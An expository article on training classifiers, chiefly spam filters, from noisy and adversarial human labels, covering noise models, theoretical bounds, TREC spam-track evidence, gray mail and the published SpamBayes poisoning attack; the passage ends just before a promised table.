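# Learning from noisy and adversarial human feedback, from spam filters to AI models

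## How systems learn from corrections, and how corrections go wrong

Learning from human feedback means training a computer system on the corrections and ratings people give its output. Spam filters, search engines, chatbots and the large language models behind them all learn this way. The system updates so that its later decisions fit the feedback better. This works well as long as the feedback is right, but people press the wrong button, they disagree about the right answer, and a few of them want the system to fail.

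### The loop

A spam filter sorts incoming messages into the inbox or the spam folder. Users can press one button to report spam that reaches the inbox, and another to rescue legitimate messages ("ham") from the spam folder. Each press supplies a labeled message, which the filter uses to adjust the weight it gives to the sender and to the words in the text. A chatbot's thumbs-up button works in a similar way, but more slowly. The user rates an answer, and the developer can add the answer and its rating to the data for the next round of training. Anyone who supplies such a label, paid or unpaid, is a rater.

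Raters differ in quality. *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) describes a search engine that learns from its own logs, treating every user as a teacher and every click as a label. Most users' clicks are informative, but some are noise. Search-engine optimizers may pose as many users and click on the pages they want to push up the rankings. Dekel and Shamir also mention paid workers on crowdsourcing sites who build bots to do their labelling. These workers don't intend to harm the learner, but their worthless labels look genuine and can do as much damage as malicious ones.

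The system's own decisions also affect which labels it gets. A user who never opens the spam folder won't correct the filter when it puts legitimate email there, and nobody can rate an answer that the chatbot did not give. Because of this feedback loop, the labels are rarely a fair sample of the system's mistakes.

When a system decides one item at a time and updates after each piece of feedback, the setting is online learning, and the usual measure of success is regret. In round t the system sees an item xₜ, predicts ŷₜ, receives the label yₜ and incurs a loss ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ), for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. After T rounds its regret is

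R(T) = Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − minₕ Σₜ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where both sums run from t = 1 to T and h ranges over a set of fixed rules. If a filter makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 messages and the best fixed rule in hindsight would have made 40, the regret is 20. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per message goes to zero.

In the formula, yₜ is the label the system received, which may be wrong. Random labeling errors have little effect on regret, because they add about the same number of apparent mistakes to both sums. But if attackers supply many of the labels, a learner can have low regret because it agrees with the attackers. One remedy is to count regret only over honest users.

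### Kinds of label error

We assume for now that every item has one right label. The noise rate, η, is the share of labels that are wrong. The simplest assumption about noise is that it is uniform. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) model uniform noise as an independent flip of a biased coin for each item. The learner gets the opposite label with probability η, which is below one half, and the right label otherwise. Accidental clicks on the spam button are close to this.

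Class-dependent noise has two rates, one for each class. In spam filtering, ρ₊ is the share of spam labelled ham, and ρ₋ is the share of ham labelled spam. Menon's *Learning from noisy binary labels* gives the example of mapping a rare animal's habitat, where a sighting is good evidence but the lack of one is not. If the learner counts every unlabelled location as a negative, all the label errors are false negatives. A spam filter that treats unreported mail as ham makes the same kind of error.

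With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies from item to item. Many customers will report a bank's genuine fraud warning because it looks like a phishing message, while hardly anyone reports a note from a friend.

Malicious errors are errors chosen by an adversary. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assume that this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of items and the learner's internal state. The adversary can also replace the whole example, whereas uniform noise changes only the label. For a spam filter, this means the attacker may write the message as well as report it. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, describe uniform noise as the mildest kind of error and malicious noise as the worst.

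These models all assume a single right label, so none of them fits honest disagreement. If one person wants a shop's newsletter and another considers it spam, each label is right for the person who gave it. But disagreement and error can produce identical data. If 60% of recipients want the newsletter and 40% do not, the filter gets the same data as if everyone wanted it and 40% of the labels were mistakes. A method that removes noise at η = 0.4 would conclude that everyone wants the newsletter, and 40% of recipients would get the wrong treatment. More labels of the same sort cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking the same people again might, because people should repeat a preference but usually won't repeat a mistake.

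### Why uniform noise mostly costs data

Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share d of all items. It can disagree with an observed label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − d)η. The sum is

η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with a share at least ε(1 − 2η) larger. When η is below 1/2, the correct rule therefore still has the fewest expected disagreements, and the noise only multiplies its lead by 1 − 2η. At η = 1/2 the lead is zero. The labels are then fair coin flips, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out, and no amount of computation can extract information from them.

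The price follows from ordinary sampling error. Chance fluctuations in an observed rate shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a lead that is 1 − 2η times as large takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to detect. That is about 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. At η = 0.45 it is 100 times. For a finite set of N candidate rules and a permitted failure probability δ, the argument gives a sufficient sample of

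m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Angluin and Laird note that Laird later improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The learner does not have to know the noise rate η beforehand. On average, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with at least that share, so the lowest disagreement rate in the sample estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure first guesses that η is below 1/4 and tests the guess on fresh examples. If the test fails, the procedure raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on until the test succeeds.

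Computation is more of a problem. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, of the form "all of these features are present", so an exact search is probably infeasible for large problems. One standard algorithm for such rules starts with every possible condition and removes each one that a positive example violates. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* shows that a single mislabelled example can make this algorithm permanently discard a correct condition. An algorithm that instead estimates how often each condition fails over a large sample avoids this weakness. The chapter proves that any efficient learner that relies only on such averages can be adapted to tolerate uniform noise at any rate below one half.

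### Correcting for a known noise rate

Class-dependent noise can bias a filter's decisions if the filter ignores it. Suppose users never report ham but leave 40% of spam unreported, and the filter treats unreported messages as ham. A message whose true probability of being spam is p then gets a spam label with probability 0.6p. A filter that flags messages more likely than not to have a spam label will flag only those with p above about 0.83. If users leave half of the spam unreported, it will flag nothing, however much data it has.

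Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, repair this by changing the loss on which the learner trains. Let L(spam) be the loss of a prediction if the message is really spam, and L(ham) the loss if it is really ham. The learner replaces the ordinary loss with

- for a spam label: [(1 − ρ₋) L(spam) − ρ₊ L(ham)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a ham label: [(1 − ρ₊) L(ham) − ρ₋ L(spam)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

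The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random label errors equals the loss on the true label. For a message that really is spam, the first line applies with probability 1 − ρ₊ and the second with probability ρ₊. When the two lines are averaged with these weights, the coefficients of L(ham) in the numerator are −(1 − ρ₊)ρ₊ and +ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), which cancel. The coefficients of L(spam) add up to (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋ = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, and dividing by the denominator leaves exactly L(spam). The case of ham is symmetrical.

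With both rates at 0.2 and a loss of 1 per mistake, a prediction that agrees with the label scores −1/3 and one that disagrees scores 4/3. A correct prediction agrees with the label 80% of the time, so its average score is zero, which matches its true loss. The correction removes the bias but makes individual scores vary more. Their spread grows as 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so with equal rates the number of examples needed to make up for the lost information again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

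The method assumes that labels flip independently, that the chance of a flip depends only on the class, and that the learner knows both flip rates, which must add up to less than 1. Knowing the rates is the easiest requirement to relax. Natarajan and colleagues tune them by cross-validation and report over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. Menon shows how to estimate the rates from the noisy labels, provided that some items are certain positives and others certain negatives. The unreported share of the most obvious spam gives ρ₊, and the reported share of the most obvious ham gives ρ₋. The same correction applies to preference pairs, where the label records which of two answers a rater preferred. Independence is harder to relax, and it fails whenever one kind of message confuses everybody or attackers coordinate.

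### Where the errors fall

The effect of wrong votes depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. For example, a mail provider might judge 100 senders by majority vote, with 100 user votes on each. Of the 10,000 votes, 1,000 are wrong, a noise rate of 10%. If the wrong votes are spread evenly, each sender gets 10 and no verdict changes. Independent random errors would give nearly the same result, because the number of wrong votes per sender would vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and it takes 51 to reverse a verdict. But if the same 1,000 wrong votes are concentrated, with 51 on each targeted sender, they reverse the verdict on 19 senders, with 31 votes left over.

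The same thing would happen, without any malice, to nineteen honest companies whose mail happens to look like phishing. An attacker differs only in finding the effective concentration of errors on purpose. The overall noise rate, the figure a provider could most easily estimate, is 10% in every case.

Angluin and Laird give an even smaller example, with only two items. In a mail version of it, there are two kinds of message, both spam. Kind A makes up 10% of the traffic, and users mislabel it 60% of the time. Kind B makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule, "both are spam", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the wrong rule, "only B is spam", disagrees with 47.2%. The wrong rule looks better even though the average noise rate is below one half, because most labels on kind A are wrong, and more data would only make the learner more confident in that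 rule.

### The limit under malicious errors

For malicious errors, Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share of examples reaches

ε / (1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, this is one example in eleven, or about 9.1%. The result holds for any algorithm, however much data and computing time it has, and for almost any set of candidate rules.

The proof constructs two cases in which the learner receives identical labels. In an example with four senders, V always sends spam, X always sends ham, and one of U and W is a spammer while the other is legitimate. Suppose U is the spammer. Honest users supply 1,000 spam labels, 900 for V and 100 for U, and the attacker adds 100 false ones for W. Honest users also supply 1,000 ham labels, 900 for X and 100 for W, and the attacker adds 100 false ones for U. U and W each end up with 100 spam labels and 100 ham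 labels. If W is the spammer instead, the honest and false labels for U and W swap, and the totals are the same. The filter can therefore only guess which of them is the spammer, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of all spam and a tenth of all ham, even though the attacker supplied only 200 of the 2,200 labels, or one in eleven. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would not help.

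Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. If the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε) by an amount Δ, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to ε/Δ², according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Learning is easier well below the limit. Kearns and Li show that at noise rates up to ε/4, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample meets the error target. For a 10% target, a learner that can find such a rule can therefore tolerate up to 2.5% corruption, but no learner can reach the target at 9.1%.

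They also showed that a learner that sees only positive examples, and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate, faces the same limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the noise it can tolerate, even when the errors are random. A filter that learned only from a "report spam" button would therefore lose most of its tolerance for honest mistakes.

The contrast between random and adversarial noise has held up, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still starts from it. Many efficient learners can reach any accuracy under random flips if the noise rate is below one half, but under adversarial noise the error essentially cannot be pushed below the noise rate. That limit applies to the total error, whereas a real attacker may care about one message or one sender. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes this objection to the classic work on poisoning, in which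 an attacker deliberately supplies bad training data. An attack on a chosen item may barely change the overall error rate, and systems that train on user-generated data, such as spam filters, are natural targets.

One defence is to limit how much any single rater can influence the result. Dekel and Shamir do this with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a weighted subset of the training examples. If the boundary is roughly right, a malicious rater's examples tend to lie on the wrong side of it and get unusually large weights. Their algorithm caps each rater's average weight at slightly above the overall average. In their illustration, with 1,000 examples and 40 raters, a quarter of them malicious, the probability that the cap affects no honest rater is above 0.93. The analysis assumes that examples are assigned to raters at random, but users of a spam button choose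 which messages to report. An attacker with 51 accounts can also cast one vote from each.

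## Spam filters trained on users' mistaken labels

Honest users mislabel email too, and much of the evidence on how this affects spam filters comes from one series of public tests. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran these tests as its spam track from 2005 to 2007. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that 35 participants submitted filters and that the tests used ten collections, with 721,461 messages in all.

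### The TREC test

The test imitates a filter at work on an inbox. The test software gives the filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter classifies each message as spam or ham and scores how likely it is to be spam. The software records both results and then supplies the correct label, which the filter can learn from before the next message arrives. Cormack (2006), in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, describes this as simulating an ideal user, who labels every message immediately and correctly. Since real people read their mail in batches, the track also had a version in which labels arrived 500 to 1,000 messages late on average. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse on this version.

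TREC reports the share of ham and the share of spam that a filter misclassifies. Moving the filter's threshold can lower one share but raise the other, so TREC also reports the chance that a random ham message gets a higher spam score than a random spam message, which does not depend on the threshold. We call this chance the ranking error.

The test needs correct labels, so the organisers took care over them. For the 2005 collection, they took email from the energy company Enron that had become public during a criminal investigation and mixed it with spam that they altered to look as if it had gone to the same recipients. They counted a message as spam if it was unwanted, sent indiscriminately, and came from someone with no current relationship with the recipient. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) explains that they did not assume a message was ham just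 because nobody had complained about it. They also kept messages that were hard to classify, because dropping them would have biased the results.

Filters trained on an ideal user's labels make very few errors. Cormack and Kołcz cite an error rate below 0.5% on the 2005 collection for logistic regression, a method that adds up a weight for each fragment of text in the message. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, reported that the best error rates were one message in a thousand or lower. They doubted that human labellers agree well enough for anyone to measure further progress.

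TREC never ran its planned test of spam filters with wrong labels. A planning notice in *TREC 2007 Spam Track* (Cormack, 2007) lists a task with "delayed/incomplete/noisy feedback", but the final programme had only delayed and incomplete feedback. In the incomplete-feedback task, performance depended heavily on whose labels a filter received. Sculley and Wachman's filters, which received labels only for one group of users' mail, had a ranking error below 0.02% on that group's mail and between 1.7% and 2% on everybody else's.

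### How often people mislabel mail

People asked to sort email into spam and ham get 3–7% of it wrong, according to the studies that Cormack and Kołcz cite. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack compared human labels with the official ones on three collections and found error rates of 4%, 5% and 16%. The last two figures come from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned one cent per label and spent an average of 16 seconds on each message. Workers needed an approval rating of at least 98% to label the collection with 5% errors, but only 95% for the one with 16%, which may also have been harder to label.

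Labels from a "report spam" button may be worse still. These users haven't agreed to label anything, and the filter's developers usually treat every unreported message as ham. Suppose an inbox receives 100 messages, 10 of them spam, and the user reports four of the spam messages. The other six enter the training data as ham, so 6% of all the messages and 60% of the spam have the wrong label, even if the user never presses the wrong button. *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh's study of personal filters trained on another filter's output, points out that mail programs typically ask for feedback only on misclassified or doubtful messages and assume that the rest were classified correctly. Any mistake the user overlooks is then fed back to the filter as a correct label.

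The most detailed data on human errors come from SpamOrHam, a website where members of the public voted on whether emails were spam. Graham-Cumming (2006) explains in *SpamOrHam* that the site's first task was to check the sorting of the 2005 TREC collection. Cormack and Kołcz randomly drew two votes for each of the 80,476 messages that had at least two, which gave them two independent sets of labels for the same mail.

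Each set differs from the TREC labels on 6.9% of the messages. In the first set, voters mislabeled 10.5% of the ham as spam, but only 4.2% of the spam as ham. One likely reason for the gap is that TREC's definition depends on whether the sender and the recipient had a relationship, and a stranger reading one email often can't tell.

The two sets also tend to be wrong on the same messages. Cormack and Kołcz's tables show that both differ from the TREC label on 1,467 messages. If the errors had been independent within ham and within spam, the expected number would be

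(3,596 × 3,586) / 34,208 + (1,939 × 1,926) / 46,268 ≈ 377 + 81 = 458.

The first term is for ham and the second for spam. In each term, the numbers in the numerator are the error counts for the two sets, and the denominator is the number of messages in that class. The actual overlap is more than three times as large. The second voter was wrong on 26.5% of the messages the first voter got wrong, but on only 5.4% of those the first got right.

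Some of these 1,467 cases may be mistakes in the TREC labels. Cormack and Kołcz also suspect that the SpamOrHam voters applied a slightly broader definition of spam, since they called 59.6% of the messages spam, compared with 57.5% in the TREC labels. But neither explanation justifies assuming that the noise is uniform. In a separate study, Kołcz and Cormack found that label errors in email depend substantially on a message's content, and that its genre is a good indicator of how likely it is to be mislabelled. They also improved filtering by treating genres separately, and report better results than any previously published on two standard collections.

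This limits what a provider can gain by asking more people, because a majority vote removes only scattered errors.

### Why filters memorise mistakes

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, believed they were the first to study how noisy labels affect modern spam filters. They found that such labels can harm or even break the best filters, including recent TREC winners. They tried several ways to make the filters more robust. These worked against uniform noise, but "natural" noise, meaning the errors of real users, remained a difficult problem.

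The filter that Sculley had developed with Wachman is a support vector machine that breaks each message into overlapping strings of four characters and gives each string a weight. The 2005 collection has 92,189 messages and more than 3.3 million different strings. Because the filter has far more weights than messages, it can nearly always find a combination of weights that fits a wrong label, which is how mistaken labels damage it.

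Whether it does so depends on its training objective, which Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, give as minimising

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ.

Here w is the list of weights, and ξᵢ measures how far message i falls short of a safe margin on the correct side of the boundary. The constant C sets how heavily these shortfalls count against keeping the weights small. With a high C, the filter fits every message it can, and with a low C, it keeps the weights small and leaves some messages unfitted. Sculley and Wachman tuned C on 6,034 messages from a public collection. Performance was equally good at every value from 10 upwards and fell sharply below 1, so they chose 100. A high C makes sense when the labels are right, because the filter can then learn from a message that doesn't fit.

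C also limits how much any one message can influence the filter. The solution has the form

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C,

where xᵢ is the list of strings in message i, scaled to length 1, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for ham. Because of the scaling, αᵢ is the amount by which message i shifts the score of an exact copy of itself. Suppose the filter gives a spam message a score of +1.5, and the user labels it ham. To fit this label with the full margin, the score has to drop to −1, a change of 2.5. At C = 100 this one message can bring about the whole change. At C = 0.5 it can contribute only 0.5, and copies of the message will still count as spam unless other labels point the same way. Dekel and Shamir's cap on each rater works on the same principle.

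Online learning makes mistaken labels more harmful, because the filter retrains only when its prediction fits a message's label poorly. It therefore skips an easy message that is labeled correctly but always retrains on one that is labeled wrongly. If a filter errs on 0.5% of mail and users err independently on 6%, the filter and the label will disagree on about 6.4% of messages, and the label will be wrong in more than nine out of ten of those cases. As the filter improves, users' errors make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. To save computing time, Sculley and Wachman's filter also adjusts only the influence of recent messages, the last 500 to 5,000 in their TREC entries, and freezes that of older ones. Once a mislabeled message has left this window, the filter can't undo its influence except by outweighing it with newer messages.

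Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on one set of SpamOrHam labels. The support vector machine came last with C at 100 and first with a much lower C. (They give the lower value as 0.1, but their name for the filter ends in 0.5, also the value Cormack and Mojdeh report.) The table shows how this and other changes affected the error rate, measured against the TREC labels, with each threshold set so that the filter misjudges ham and spam equally often.

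| Filter | Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | C lowered from 100 | 5.99% | 1.82% |
| Logistic regression | Learning rate cut to a tenth | 4.27% | 2.13% |
| Logistic regression | Eight copies | 4.27% | 2.18% |
| Compression model | Eight copies | 2.75% | 2.07% |
| Bogofilter (open source) | Eight copies | 2.88% | 2.49% |
| Naive Bayes on character strings | Eight copies | 4.62% | 4.84% |
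| Naive Bayes on words | Eight copies | 4.14% | 4.70% |

A lower learning rate reduces the effect of each label. In the "eight copies" version, each copy of the filter trains on a different eighth of the messages, so a wrong label affects only one copy. Splitting the messages this way didn't help naive Bayes, which counts how often each string or word appears in spam and in ham. One wrong label hardly changes those counts, and the split probably left each copy with less to learn from. Cormack and Mojdeh also describe naive Bayes as a somewhat weaker method that 5% noise barely affects. This fits the theoretical result that learners that rely only on averages can tolerate uniform noise.

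The support vector machine's last place may not hold for other mail. Cormack and Kołcz also used 198,574 messages from a 2008 spam-filtering contest, which the recipients had labelled. On these, the version with C = 100 came third of the 11 filters that completed the run, and splitting it into eight copies raised its measured error from 6.2% to 8.0%. The version with the lower C is not among the 11.

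Another approach is to make the filter too simple to memorise mistaken labels. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack trained filters that use between 2 and 64 strings instead of millions. These were mostly worse than full-sized filters when the training labels were accurate. But when the labels came from users, several of them beat a support vector machine that used every string on two of the three collections, even though the machine's low C of 0.05 already limited how closely it fit the labels.

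### Testing a filter against wrong labels

Wrong labels also distort measurements of a filter's performance. If a filter errs on a share f of messages and the test labels are wrong on a larger share e, the measured error can be anywhere from e − f to e + f. It is highest when the filter and the labels are never wrong about the same message, and lowest when every message the filter gets wrong is also mislabelled, because the test then counts the filter's errors as correct. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter with a true error of 0.5%, tested on labels with 6% errors. Its measured error will be between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with a true error of 1% could have a measured error anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it might look better than the first filter.

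If the two kinds of error were independent, the measured error would be e + f(1 − 2e), the same formula as for a candidate rule under uniform noise, and anyone who knew e could solve for f. But a filter trained on users' labels may learn the mistakes that users share. If the test labels come from the same sort of user, the test will count those mistakes as correct.

Even one wrong label can matter when filters are nearly perfect. In the 2007 TREC test, all three of Sculley and Wachman's filters confidently classified message 23,337, a German stock tip in capital letters, as spam, but its official label was ham. The filters' ranking error jumped at that point and took a long time to recover. Sculley and Wachman attribute the jump to the wrong label, but some of it may not reflect damage to the filters. When a message labeled ham scores above nearly all the spam, that message alone raises the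 ranking error by at most one divided by the number of ham messages. The collection had 25,220 ham messages, so the maximum increase was about 0.004 percentage points, and the filters' final ranking errors were only about 0.01%.

To get around bad test labels, Cormack and Kołcz compare two filters only on the messages where they disagree, and use an independent third label to decide each case. The third labeller can be less accurate than the filters, as long as it is better than chance. The method can also compare a filter with a set of labels. Where the support vector machine with the lower C disagreed with TREC's official labels, the second set of SpamOrHam labels matched the filter's significantly more often than TREC's, even though the filter had been trained on labels with an error rate of nearly 7%.

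They then combined the outputs of all the filters into a new set of labels and used it as the standard. The best filter's error was 0.85% against this standard, compared with 1.82% against the TREC labels and 6.76% against the second SpamOrHam set. The ranking of the filters changed little, so the wrong labels had mainly inflated the error rates.

This led Cormack and Kołcz to dispute the 2008 finding on natural noise, which Cormack himself had co-written. In the earlier paper, a support vector machine with strong regularization (a low C) had performed well with artificial noise but was mediocre with natural noise. Cormack and Kołcz got the same mediocre result when they measured ranking error using the TREC labels. The filter scored 0.30%, tied for eighth of 17, while the best scored 0.14%. With the combined labels, its ranking error was 0.041%, the lowest of all. This is probably because,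 when a test label is wrong, the ranking error penalizes a filter more for a confident correct answer than for a less confident one, whereas the plain error rate counts one mistake for each. Cormack and Kołcz conclude that strong regularization had worked in 2008 and that errors in the test labels had hidden this. In their view, filters handle natural noise about as well as random noise.

Cormack and Kołcz are probably right about the measurement, but this doesn't settle whether natural noise is harmless. All the filters behind the combined labels had trained on SpamOrHam votes. If voters misjudge a whole genre of mail, the filters can all learn the same mistake and pass it on to the combined labels. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge a risk of "group think" among the filters. They also define the true label as whatever the majority of SpamOrHam's users would say, so a mistake most users share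 is correct by definition. Their results show that a filter can predict the majority's opinion much better than a single voter does, but we can't use labels from the same voters to test whether it can avoid the majority's errors.

### Mail on which users rightly differ

Users can disagree about whether a message is spam without any of them being mistaken. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) use the term "gray mail" for messages that could reasonably be considered either spam or ham, such as newsletters and legitimate advertising. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial mail from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. Many people also report a newsletter as spam when they get tired of it, instead of unsubscribing, and some companies keep sending mail after people have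 unsubscribed.

Yih and colleagues tested four ways of finding gray mail without anyone having to label it as such:

- take the messages about which an ordinary spam filter is least certain
- train ten filters on separate parts of the data and take the messages on which they disagree
- train a detector on mail from senders for whom between 20% and 80% of the labels are spam
- train a detector on mass mailings with the same mix of labels, using near-identical copies sent to different people

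The data came from Hotmail, which polled more than 100,000 volunteers a day about their own mail. The researchers trained on 800,000 messages and tested on 418 that they had examined by hand, judging 163 of them to be gray. The detector trained on mass mailings was the most precise, but the ten filters did better when the goal was to catch more than about 80% of the gray mail. The single filter's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether a message was gray. Yih and colleagues suggest that an uncertain result may only mean that a spam message nearly got past the filter.

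Scattered mistakes rarely produce mixed labels on a mass mailing. The method considers only mailings with more than 10 copies. If 11 people receive the same message and each has a 5% chance of mislabeling it, the chance that at least three do, enough to pass the 20% mark, is about 1.5%. Mixed labels still don't prove that people want different things, because a message that confuses most people for the same reason, such as a genuine fraud warning from a bank, would also pass as gray.

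Yih and colleagues then used the detector to divide the training data and trained one filter on gray mail and another on the rest. At low rates of misclassified ham, this reduced missed spam by 2–6%. The gain is modest, perhaps because both filters classify a given message the same way for every user. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) shows that even an optimal filter does badly on gray mail if it doesn't account for each user's preferences. The paper adds a small model of those preferences to the shared filter. This caught as much as 40% more of the spam in gray mail, again at low rates of misclassified ham.

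*Going Mini* describes one earlier user model as, in effect, adding a single number for each user to the shared filter's score. This makes the filter stricter for users who keep reporting newsletters as spam and more lenient for those who move them out of the spam folder. But a single number can't represent a user who wants one shop's newsletter and not another's. To learn such preferences, the filter has to use the content of each user's mail, and because a single user supplies few labels, each mistaken label has more influence.

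## Poisoned training mail in SpamBayes

An attacker can ruin a spam filter even when every label it learns from is right. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends the victim spam that contains many words from legitimate mail. The victim correctly labels it as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. It then holds back legitimate messages that contain them. Better labelling would not help, because there is no label noise to remove.

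In the paper's scenario, an organisation trains one copy of SpamBayes on all its users' mail and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. The attacker only needs to get messages into the training data, which is easy because anyone can send email. If the organisation trains on everything it receives, it will train on the attack mail too. If users label messages by hand, they will correctly mark the attack mail as spam, but it will still enter the training data. Even if the filter trains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that it misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any text in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and that attack mail always enters the training data as spam.

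### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). If the training data contain N_S spam and N_H ham messages, of which N_S(w) and N_H(w) contain the word w, the raw score is

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

This formula compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of ham that does. A message counts only once for each word, even if it repeats the word. The formula comes from *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (Robinson, 2003). Robinson wanted the score not to depend on how much of a user's mail is spam.

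A word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham has a raw score of 1, although one message is very little evidence. Robinson therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n).

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score of an unknown word, and s sets how strongly x counts. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5, which gives the word in this example a score of 0.75.

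To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling significance tests. For m tokens,

H = 1 − χ²₂ₘ(−2 Σ ln f(w)),

S = 1 − χ²₂ₘ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w))),

I = (1 + H − S) / 2,

where χ²₂ₘ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. If most of the scores are near 0, H is close to 0 and S close to 1, so the message score I is close to 0. If most are near 1, I is close to 1. A message with strong evidence on both sides has H and S both near 0, which puts I near 0.5. Robinson's example is a spam message that someone forwards to a friend in a conversation about spam.

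By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if its score I is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" verdict on ham nearly as bad as a "spam" verdict, because the filter saves no time if the user still has to sort the mail.

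### What the attack does to a word

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a supplier's name appears in 20 of the ham messages and 2 of the spam. Its raw score is 2/22, or about 0.09. Now the attacker sends 101 messages that contain the name, so that 1% of all training messages are attack mail. The name now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score becomes

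(5,000 × 103) / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20) ≈ 0.83.

Rare legitimate words are more vulnerable to this attack than common ones. A common word that appears in 500 ham and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23. Raising this word to 0.5 would take 500 attack messages, whereas 19 would push the supplier's name past that score. A word the filter has never seen is even easier to poison. Its smoothed score goes from 0.5, where the filter ignores it, to more than 0.99.

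The attack also raises the scores of whole messages. A legitimate message might have ten significant words, five like the supplier's name and five like the common word. With Robinson's starting values, its score rises from below 0.001 before the attack to 0.62 afterwards, which makes the message "unsure". If eight of the ten words are rare, the score after the attack is 0.95, and the message goes to the spam folder.

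One attack message, like a single wrong label, adds only one to the count of any word, but it can contain any number of different words.

### Dictionary and focused attacks

Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score and doesn't change any other word's score. A message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that an extra word can only help the attacker, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible token. Their dictionary attack approximates this with a long word list. One version uses the 98,568 words in the English dictionary of Aspell, a spelling checker. The other uses the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an internet discussion network.

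An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs only the words in that message. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. In their example, a contractor tries to keep rival bids from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees.

They tested both attacks on the 2005 TREC collection. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 copies of the Usenet message made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell version did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that appear in real mail. Most of the damage from the Usenet attack was avoidable in principle. It caused errors on about 18% of all mail in this inbox, while Kearns and Li's limit rules out only error rates below about 1% when 1% of the examples are corrupted.

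Nelson and colleagues add that an attacker who sends 1% or 2% of the messages contributes a much larger share of the text. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original 10,000 messages, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. Each Usenet attack message was more than 300 times as long as an average original message. At 1% of the messages, the attacker would have supplied about three-quarters of all the tokens. A provider that checked message length would notice such mail immediately.

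*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack mail. The table shows how SpamBayes classified legitimate messages.

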